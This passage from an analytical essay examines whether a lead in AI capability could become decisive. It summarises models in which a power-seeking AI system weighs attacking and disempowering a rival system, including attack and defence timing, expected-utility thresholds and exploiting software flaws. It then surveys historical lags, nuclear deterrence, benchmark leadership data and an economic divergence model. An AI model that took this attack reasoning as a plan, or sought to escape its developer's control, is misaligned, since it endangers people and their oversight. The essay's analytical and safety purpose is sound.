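The choice of formula can determine whether A's lead becomes more or less useful over time. In the earlier example, where strength grows with the square of time and B is four months behind A, the ratio of A's strength to B's shrank while the difference grew. With *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, both formulas give A a 69 per cent chance of winning at month 12. At month 48, the ratio formula gives 54 per cent and the difference formula 98 per cent. A should therefore attack early if the ratio decides the contest, but can wait if the difference does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave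 open whether relative strength decides such conflicts at all.

### Is an attack quicker than a defence?

The head start A needs is the attack time minus the defence time, so it matters a great deal which is longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that defence takes longer, drawing on research into the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. They report that in computer security, this research suggests attackers have the advantage, at least when neither side invests much.

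An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose B's software has 100 flaws. If A and B each find one at random, the chance that they find the same one is 1 in 100, so A almost always has a way in. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), whose work Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein summarise, argue that the balance may tilt towards defence as both sides invest more. If each side independently finds half of the flaws, A knows of about 25 that B has not fixed. If each finds 90 per cent, about 9 remain, and if each finds 99 per cent, only about one does. So more effort on both sides creates more openings at first, but eventually closes them.

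This weakens the case for a quick attack. Defenders do best when the search for flaws is very thorough, as it presumably would be between advanced AI systems fighting for survival. A's lead strengthens the case for attack, because B will have had less time to search. If B has 100 flaws, and A has found 99 of them when B has found only 50, A can exploit about 50 that B doesn't know about.

A break-in also achieves much less than the attack in the model, which has to disempower B permanently. B might run in several data centres, and its developer would probably keep copies offline. A would have to destroy or capture every copy, or stop people from restarting B, and the developer could call on the police and perhaps an army. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that computer security strongly shaped their picture of conflict, including the idea that a single attack can destroy a system and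 a single defence can protect it for good. For that reason they don't apply the model to a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. But if people fought to protect B, A's attack would partly become that kind of war, and the attack time could be far longer than for a cyber attack.

The security studies that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite for the attacker's advantage date from 2005 to 2019, before AI did much of the work of attack or defence. They also cite a more sceptical study from 2017. AI that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends largely on what happens after it finds them. A defender can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and can fix a flaw everywhere at once if it controls all its machines. An organisation that takes weeks to test and install each repair gives attackers those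 weeks to exploit the flaw. B could make repairs quickly if it could rewrite its own systems, but having to wait for human approval would leave it vulnerable for longer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose that developers find and repair weaknesses while they are still building a system, if possible with AI that does this automatically. B would then start with part of its defence complete. This saves B at most three days in the example with a 30-day attack, a 3-day defence and a 27-day threshold, but it matters much more when a defence takes months. The repairs would also make it harder for a misaligned system to disempower people.

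In earlier work on this balance, the rivals were usually states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states' welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as attacking gets easier, and recovers somewhat when offence becomes very strong. Both states can arm from the start. If A is deployed months before B, only A can exploit an advantage in attacking, so B's welfare may not recover when offence is very strong.

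### Would A choose to attack?

Up to this point A attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let it choose by expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible result by its probability and picking the action with the highest total. Let *V* be the value to A of a successful attack, *F* that of a failed one, *N* that of leaving B alone, and *p* the probability that an attack would succeed. A attacks if *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently if

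*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

A can succeed in two ways, because B's defence may come too late or B may never mount one. The probability *p* covers both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect *V* to be far above *N*, because victory removes a competitor permanently. They expect *N* to be somewhat above *F*, because a failed attack wastes resources and may provoke B. If *V* is 100, *N* is 10 and *F* is 0, A attacks whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If failure were no worse than leaving B alone, any chance of success would be enough.

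A would be more cautious if failure carried a heavier penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade with B. If *F* falls from 0 to −200, A needs a 70 per cent chance of success. A would also be more cautious if total victory would advance its goal only slightly more than leaving B alone. If leaving B alone is worth 95 out of 100, A needs a chance better than 95 per cent and would hold back even with the 92 per cent chance in the earlier example. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving systems goals of this kind, which stop rewarding further gains or give little weight to the distant future. The theorem-proving A's goal has no such limit. A also has to consider that B, if left alone, may overtake it and attack, which lowers *N*.

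B's decision is easier. B loses everything if it is attacked without a defence, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to defend itself even if it thinks it has only a small chance of being ready in time. This assumes that defence takes very few resources. If it took half of B's computing power for a year, B would also have to consider how likely an attack was.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow each system to attack, defend or do neither. If A is defending, B's attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than A's defence time. Attacking would also leave B defenceless if A attacked first, so they think B is unlikely to try. They expect A to attack rather than defend, because they think a failed attack would leave A about as well off as a successful defence, since A survives in both cases but faces a hostile rival.

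That ranking leaves out retaliation, which they had earlier counted as a possible consequence of failure. The model has only one round, so B never gets to strike back. If a failed attack could lead to A's destruction, A would do better to defend itself first whenever its chance of success was low. A would also have to be more careful if B could watch its preparations, because B is probably very likely to defend once it sees an attack coming.

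### When A does not know that it is first

A could be wrong about being first, because another company might have been running a more advanced system in secret since November. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent this doubt by letting the lag be negative. If a system is sure the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, it assigns a probability of one half to a lag of +6 months and one half to a lag of −6 months.

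One argument is that a system is less likely to attack if it doubts that it is ahead. A system that may be behind has a smaller chance of succeeding, and it has more to fear from being attacked, so defence becomes more valuable to it. This would be a reason to keep systems uncertain about their position.

The first of these effects follows directly from the model. The second is less reliable, because a defence saves the system that is behind only if it is ready before the leader's attack, which requires the attack to take longer than the lag and the defence combined. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is six months, an attacking leader will disable the second system whether or not it has begun a defence. Fear of being second then gives a system no reason to defend, while attacking at least wins if it is first. Doubt about position should make systems more defensive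 when defences are quick compared with attacks, or when nobody knows which is quicker, but it may do little when a head start is decisive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting what the systems know about each other's capabilities, since A would then be less confident of winning. Political scientists often hold that better information prevents wars by helping the two sides reach a deal, but the model rules out deals.

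### More than one rival

If A has several rivals, it must satisfy the attack condition against each of them to achieve a unipolar outcome. Each rival has its own lag and defence time, so the closest one often sets the tightest deadline. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that A would have to divide its resources among its attacks, which would slow each one. Lags also tend to be shorter when there are more projects, because the projects' capabilities are closer together, although a sudden jump by one project could still leave a long lag behind it.

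If A has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each rival and these chances are independent, it has a 59 per cent chance of disabling all its rivals if there are five and a 35 per cent chance if there are ten. The chances may not be independent, because rivals that run the same software share the same flaws, and one attack might work on all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore consider variety among AI systems a protection, since A would have to plan a separate attack for each design. They also point out that A could gain a great deal from disabling only its most important rivals, even if others survived.

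When A is also unsure whether it is ahead, rivals make attacking more dangerous, because any system ahead of A could disable it while it prepares. A finished defence would protect A against all of them at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect systems in this situation to lean towards defence, again provided the defence can be ready in time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would welcome the survival of several powerful AI systems, because they tentatively judge that people are safer with several than with one. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. There is then a 90 per cent chance that a single winner would not share them, whereas about a tenth of a large number of survivors would. This argument depends on the systems turning out differently from one another. If developers all use similar training methods, they may all succeed or all fail at giving their systems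 human values. Several surviving systems could also fight a long war with human casualties, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent conflict would count against their view.

They are also cautious about encouraging more AI projects to create a balance of power. More projects would make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking systems, and harder to detect and disable any that someone did build. More varied designs would make it harder to use one alignment method on all systems.

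## How long a lead is said to be enough, and how long are real leads?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose the attack times in their examples for illustration, so thresholds such as 27 or 50 days don't show how long a real head start must be. Other writers have tried to estimate that from history by asking how far ahead one side had to be to overwhelm another, and how much faster advanced AI would let someone gain such a lead. In nearly all their examples, a state holds the lead.

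### Lags in past technology races

Bostrom's book lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to acquire, and gives the approximate time between the first country's success and the second's.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
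| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Three of these lags were four months or less and three were at least three years, so it is hard to name a typical one. Bostrom drew his range of a few months to a few years from them. The followers often had help from spies and published research, and knowing that something could be done encouraged them to try. Bostrom still doubts that lags will shrink to nothing, because one project will happen to have better staff or a better idea. He adds that a rival may need many months to switch to the better approach, even if it can watch everything the leader does.

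Bostrom also gives an example of a takeoff of intermediate length, in which AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached crossover, and Bostrom thinks that would be decisive. Any lead of more than three months would have the same effect. The lead only has to be longer than the time from crossover to strong superintelligence, so if that took three weeks, a month's lead would be enough.

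No country on the list used its lead to take over the world. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb came closest to making that possible, and readers of Grace's guide disagreed about how close. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. It might have responded to the bombing by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the second reader is right, a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb was not a long enough lead to take over the world.

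### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo argues in a 2019 essay for AI Impacts that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 90 per cent of the time.

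He supports this mostly with examples of weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, when one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side would be limited only by its ammunition. He adds that any of the great powers of 1910 could have seized Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. This last example also shows why nobody conquered the world, since the leading power always had a rival less than 30 years behind.

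Kokotajlo assumes a soft takeoff 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, so thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage in that world, but he later accepted that such a lead would be much harder to keep than he had argued.

In his scenario, the leading project is a year ahead when it stops publishing, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at the speeds he gives, 10 to 100 times the industrial-era rate, it equals 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times the industrial-era rate, which is towards the top of his range.

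In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a single war, the Gulf War, as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten times the normal pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, but fitting it into one year would require a pace 20 to 30 times faster than normal.

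Aschenbrenner thinks "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in that time. The leader might not need new weapons factories if its AI could hack the other side's military and shut it down. His reasoning is the same as Bostrom's about the final sprint, and it depends on such a sprint happening.

AI companies have made similar claims about themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction is about the gap between the leading companies and everyone else, so it could hold even if the leaders kept overtaking one another.

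*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence and sets out what the case for racing requires. The leader's military capability would have to jump very fast, because rivals with their own projects could keep up with a gradual rise. The leader would also have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation.

### Fuel, factories and local allies

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a country's strength depends on the world around it. The Germany of 1939 relied on foreign trade and had no large reserves of fuel or munitions. If it were sent back to 1910, its tanks would conquer Europe quickly but then run out of petrol, because Europe couldn't supply enough fuel or steel. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could seize western Europe's industry first, or spend a year or two reorganising its own economy. The reader did not think 1910 industry could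 supply the German army.

The same objection applies to an AI system that is ahead in designs. If A works out how to build a much better chip, it still needs a factory that can make it. The factory's suppliers are no further ahead than anyone else's, and B can buy from them too.

The reader's other example was Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons used against the American invasion in 2001 dated from a war that had ended in 1989. Despite this huge technological gap, the United States failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but was unsure what it implied for AI. The example matters most if the leading system wants to govern people, because a system that only wants to disable a rival's data centre doesn't have to win over a population.

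The Spanish conquests in the Americas seem to be evidence for the opposite view. Readers of Grace's guide noted that Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others pointed out that European diseases killed many of the defenders, that the Spaniards captured or killed the defenders' leaders, and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thought the allies made the conquests a better model for AI, since an AI system could also take power by advising one human faction in a war against others. The conquests show that a small force can win, but if disease and alliances explain much of their success, nobody can say how many years of technological lead the Spaniards needed.

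Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being slightly ahead in AI is worth much in war. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. There may be no level at which a one-level lead gives dominance, though people who favour a race seem to assume there is one. A leader at level 30, for example, may be able to dominate only a rival still at level 15. Work they cite by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed more slowly than AI software, so a country with slightly better AI might not be able to build drones much faster than its rival.

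This objection is strong against a lead of weeks but weaker against a lead of years. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate factories too, and a country that automated its factories two years before its rival could have far more drones by the time the rival started. The value of a lead therefore depends on how quickly better software results in more hardware.

### Nuclear retaliation

A state with nuclear weapons can be far behind in everything else and still be dangerous to attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain that deterrence depends on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on matters that Russia cares enough about, because Russia can always raise the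 risk of nuclear war.

An attacker could remove this protection by destroying all of the other side's weapons at once, by cutting the links between its leaders and its forces, or by shooting down whatever it launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this, using better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

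Winter-Levy's answer is partly about physics. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are hard to hear over the noise of the ocean, and the area to search is tens of millions of square miles. Defenders can also respond cheaply, with decoys, jamming, recorded submarine noises and netting over roads that mobile launchers use. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every one. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is about 60 per cent.

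Lalwani adds that nobody can test a first strike in advance. A president whose AI reported the location of every Chinese warhead would have to decide whether to believe it, and could find out if it was right only by launching hundreds of missiles. Better AI can raise the true chance of success without giving anyone good reason to be confident of it. This uncertainty matters less to an actor willing to gamble, as Bostrom thinks an AI system might be.

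Winter-Levy grants that states could be vulnerable for a time if AI advances faster than they can adapt. He thinks the most worrying case is AI that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects, because other states might not notice. They would notice sensors all over the ocean floor or a new missile shield, and could respond. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks a first strike could become feasible if AI made large structures in space much cheaper and sped up military research. Missile defences would then let the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. But the attacker would have to launch the satellites and build the interceptors, so it would need to keep a few weeks' lead in software long enough to turn it into a lead in equipment.

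Nuclear weapons protect states, and B has none. If A only wanted to disable B, nuclear weapons would matter only if a government treated an attack on B as an attack on itself. If A wanted to control the world, it would have to deal with nuclear weapons, but threats against cities might not deter a system that doesn't care about people. Pimpale makes a similar point about terrorists and some dictators. A would still have reason to avoid losing the data centres and power stations it runs on.

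### How long AI models have stayed ahead

The best public record of leads between AI models comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In July 2026, Epoch published a finding by its researcher Jaeho Lee that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

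Kokotajlo's corrected model would predict the fall from a year to seven weeks if developers share much of their progress and that progress has sped up. More companies competing at the top would also produce the same fall.

A model's time at the top lasts until another public model exceeds its score. If a rival made the other model, this is roughly the first developer's clock-time lead. But often the same developer made both. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 comes just before its o3-pro. A developer that overtakes itself is still ahead of its rivals, so seven weeks probably understates a company's typical lead. It may be closer to the typical lead of an individual system, because a successor with a different goal ends that system's lead just as a rival would.

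The scores are also too imprecise to confirm some changes of leader. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, beat it 104 days later with 144.6, and o3 scored 147.1 16 days after that. Epoch's 90 per cent ranges for o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini (142.6 to 147.3) overlap, so o1 may have kept its lead for longer than the record shows. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises by just under two points in seven weeks, which is less than the width of either range.

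Epoch AI names other weaknesses in its index. It recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so an old model's score can move slightly. Developers may publish only flattering results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train models for particular benchmarks, which makes them look better than they are. If followers do this more than leaders, real gaps are larger than the index shows.

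The possibility that extra training for benchmarks has inflated a follower's score matters most for open-weight models and for comparisons between countries. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Comparing it with the best closed American model would measure both the gap between China and the United States and the gap between open-weight and closed models. At the recent pace, a seven-point difference on the index would amount to a lag of about six months. If benchmark training had added two points to the follower's score, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

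Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that Chinese models were at best level with the second tier of American developers. He expected Western companies' better algorithms to be worth ten or even a hundred times more compute within a few years, but thought China could match the United States by stealing them. Converting that compute advantage into time requires a guess about how fast China's stock of chips will grow. If the stock tripled every year, China would need about two years to make up a tenfold disadvantage and about four to make up a hundredfold one.

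### What a few months are worth

The length of tasks that AI can complete alone shows more concretely how much can change in a few months. Amadori and colleagues cite METR measurements in which this length rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. That rise implies a doubling time of less than five months, shorter than the seven months they report as METR's longer-run estimate.

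| Doubling time of task length | Leader's advantage with a seven-week lead | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |

If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a developer that is four months ahead has AI that can handle a two-day task when its rival's can handle a one-day task. That is a large commercial advantage, but it is far smaller than the gap between the two armies in the Gulf War.

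The same leads could matter far more after full automation of AI research. At the pace Davidson and Houlden estimate for the start of that period, a seven-week lead would make the leader's software about 20 times better, and the four-month lead in the earlier example made it about 4,000 times better. These ratios are not comparable with task lengths, but they show that the value of a lead depends heavily on when the leader has it.

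### Models that developers hold back

Epoch's record uses release dates, but developers may finish a model long before they release it. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in June, the public lead is one month but the true lead is three. The true lead is the public lead plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. It can also be shorter than the public lead, if the follower held its model back for longer than the leader did.

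Cryptography provides an extreme case from before modern AI. Academics published two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978, so anyone judging from publications would have put them first. It later emerged that British government cryptographers had known of both ideas since the early 1970s.

Anthropic gave selected partners its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale. Anthropic used some of its lead to help defenders, which would make an attack with this model harder by the time rivals had an equally capable one.

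The months before release may be the most useful part of a lead for an AI system, because it can speed up research inside its developer's data centre before competitors know what it can do. But the lead belongs to the developer until the system escapes the developer's control.

### Are real leads long enough?

The table uses Kokotajlo's threshold of 30 years to compare the claims with real leads. It shows how long a lead must be to equal 30 years of industrial-era progress at various speeds, and how many years of that progress leads of seven weeks and four months would equal.

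| Speed compared with the industrial era | Lead worth 30 years | Value of seven weeks | Value of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 13 years | 33 years |
| 220 times | 7 weeks | 30 years | 73 years |

If progress were ten times faster, even GPT-4's one-year lead would fall well short of the threshold. A four-month lead would reach it only if progress were about 90 times faster, and a seven-week lead would require more than twice the highest speed Kokotajlo considered. The required speeds would be even higher if leads shrank as progress accelerated.

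The public record therefore gives little support to the idea that whoever is ahead today could overpower the rest in a conventional war. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that if AI resembles electricity or stealth bombers, being behind matters only if a war breaks out at a bad moment, since the country behind can otherwise copy the technology and catch up.

Present leads look more dangerous when compared with the thresholds that don't depend on armies. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of a 30-day attack and a 3-day defence, A needs a lead of 27 days. A seven-week lead is well over that, although the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 would not have been enough. Seven weeks would also be enough in Bostrom's example if the sprint from crossover to superintelligence took less time than that. Nobody has observed such an attack or sprint, so these thresholds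 are much more speculative than the ones drawn from wars. They are also the most relevant to an AI system, which would start with software and no army.

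## Does control of compute and capital make a lead permanent?

A leader that is ahead only in software may be able to turn its lead into money and hardware before its rivals catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models this possibility for two competing economies. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the gap keeps widening and no policy available to the follower could close it in time to matter. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because an economy could become a hundred times richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to conquer it. The leader in the model is a state or bloc of states, and its AI systems do what their operators want.

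### How one gap feeds another

Sytsma tracks the gaps between leader and follower in how good their AI is (technology, *x*), how much work it does (deployment, *z*), and how much capacity they have to run it (hardware, *h*). Some versions add a gap in capital, such as factories and other equipment. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

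He assumes that AI can replace a human worker in any job. Suppose the leader runs ten AI workers for each person, the follower runs one, and each AI worker is as productive as a person. The leader then has 11 units of labour per head and the follower has 2, so the deployment gap is ln(11/2), or about 1.7. The income gap, *y*, is 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, plus 0.3 times the capital gap.

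Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = λ<sub>z</sub>*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)

d*h*/d*t* = λ<sub>h</sub>*h* + μ*y*

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would change on its own. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. For example, if λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> means that better AI speeds up the leader's AI research enough to widen the gap, as in an intelligence explosion.

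The other letters stand for how strongly the gaps affect one another. β is how much the leader's AI improves through wide use, ρ is how much better AI increases use, μ is how much extra income goes into hardware, and τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment. These effects form two loops. In the "development flywheel", wide use produces data that improve the AI, and better AI is used more widely. In the hardware-reinvestment loop, income pays for hardware, more hardware allows more use, use improves the AI, and better AI raises income.

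### When the gaps close

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Technology and deployment decide whether the gaps widen | Technology and hardware decide |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly | Technology, hardware and capital decide together |

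With plenty of hardware, the gaps close if λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> is negative and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is greater than βρ. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year without the other, so that λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps widen.

When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, a lead that would otherwise fade will grow if βμ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ). A chip shortage slows the leader's expansion, but it can also protect the lead, because the follower has less income to spend on chips. Slow investment gives the follower more time, because a new technology gap at first has only 70 per cent of its eventual direct effect on income. The rest comes as the leader accumulates capital.

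None of these conditions depends on the length of the head start. In this model, the lead keeps growing if the feedback is strong enough and fades otherwise, however short or long the head start was. The length affects only how large the gap is on a given date.

### A lead that grows and a lead that fades

In Sytsma's development-flywheel example, technology, deployment and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, but β and ρ are both 0.9, μ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. In his "scaling wall" example, the gaps would shrink by 25 per cent a year on their own, and the links are much weaker (β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01). In both, investment is fast, AI workers are only as productive as people, and a six-month head start adds to each gap at a rate of 0.5 a year.

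The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's. It comes from solving Sytsma's equations with a head start that stops abruptly, whereas he lets it fade.

| Years since the start | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 19 | 1.06 |
| 13 | 110 | 1.03 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.01 |

In the flywheel example, hardware runs short almost immediately, so reinvestment sustains the lead from then on. If hardware were unlimited, the leader would be 100 times richer after about three and a half years rather than 13 years. If the leader put so little into hardware that μ fell below about 0.036, the gaps would close.

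The million-fold gap comes from the equations and is not a believable forecast. Sytsma calls his linear equations an approximation and notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

### How often the leader pulls away

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing values uniformly at random from wide ranges.

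| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub>, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Spread of past research; forecasts of automated AI research |
| λ<sub>z</sub>, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Adoption of smartphones |
| λ<sub>h</sub>, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| β and ρ, learning and adoption | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, income into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Present spending, up to wartime mobilisation |
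| τ, effect of hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Productivity of an AI worker | 1 to 16 times a person's | Longer hours and possible extra efficiency |
| Head start | 0 to 1 a year in each gap, for 3 to 24 months | Chosen to cover extreme cases |

The upper limit for λ<sub>x</sub> has a large effect on the results. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software has recently been doubling about every six months, and assumes that automating research makes this four times faster. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. This gives an upper limit of about 0.5, but the two fractions are little more than guesses.

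He counts a run as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast / slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
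| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income averaged only about 30 per cent more than the follower's, so an observer might have trouble telling such a run from one in which the lead was fading.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove it in two. A shorter essay about the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that runs with an intelligence explosion took a median of about ten years to reach the gap, though some took only three. Runs without one took a median of about 14.5 years.

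About half of all runs ended in a 100-fold gap, but this share depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters. Five-eighths of the range for λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, and every run with a positive value diverges. About 78 per cent of these runs should have reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of the others. If an intelligence explosion had a one-in-ten chance, the same results would give an overall share of about 13 per cent. Sytsma presents the simulations as a study of what could happen, not a forecast.

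### When the follower responds

Sytsma also tested responses that the follower could make when the leader was already five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for example through controls on chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

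| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: weak / medium / strong | 3.0 / 6.2 / 11.5 | 30.1 / 67.5 / 92.8 |
| Containment: weak / medium / strong | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 9.6 / 14.5 / 19.3 |

In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully.

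This doesn't hold in his flywheel example. Suppose the follower begins weak denial in year 2, when the leader is only twice as rich. The gap still reaches about 240-fold by year 20. If the follower instead waits until year 6, when the leader is five times as rich, but uses strong denial, the gap is below sixfold at year 20. Strong denial nearly stops the reinvestment loop, while weak denial only slows it.

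A gap kept below 100-fold through year 20 may still reach 100-fold later. In the same example, medium denial from year 6 counts as a success because it holds the gap to about 31-fold at year 20, but the gap would reach 100-fold about five years after that.

The model leaves out much that could help a follower, including allies, trade with the leader and other countries. It treats chips, data centres and electricity as a single stock of hardware. Sytsma shows that the leader can pull away even if AI is only a partial substitute for people, though extra AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work. He also assumes developers avoid alignment failures and keep control of their systems, so his results apply to an AI system only if it controls an economy or something like one.

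### Who has the compute

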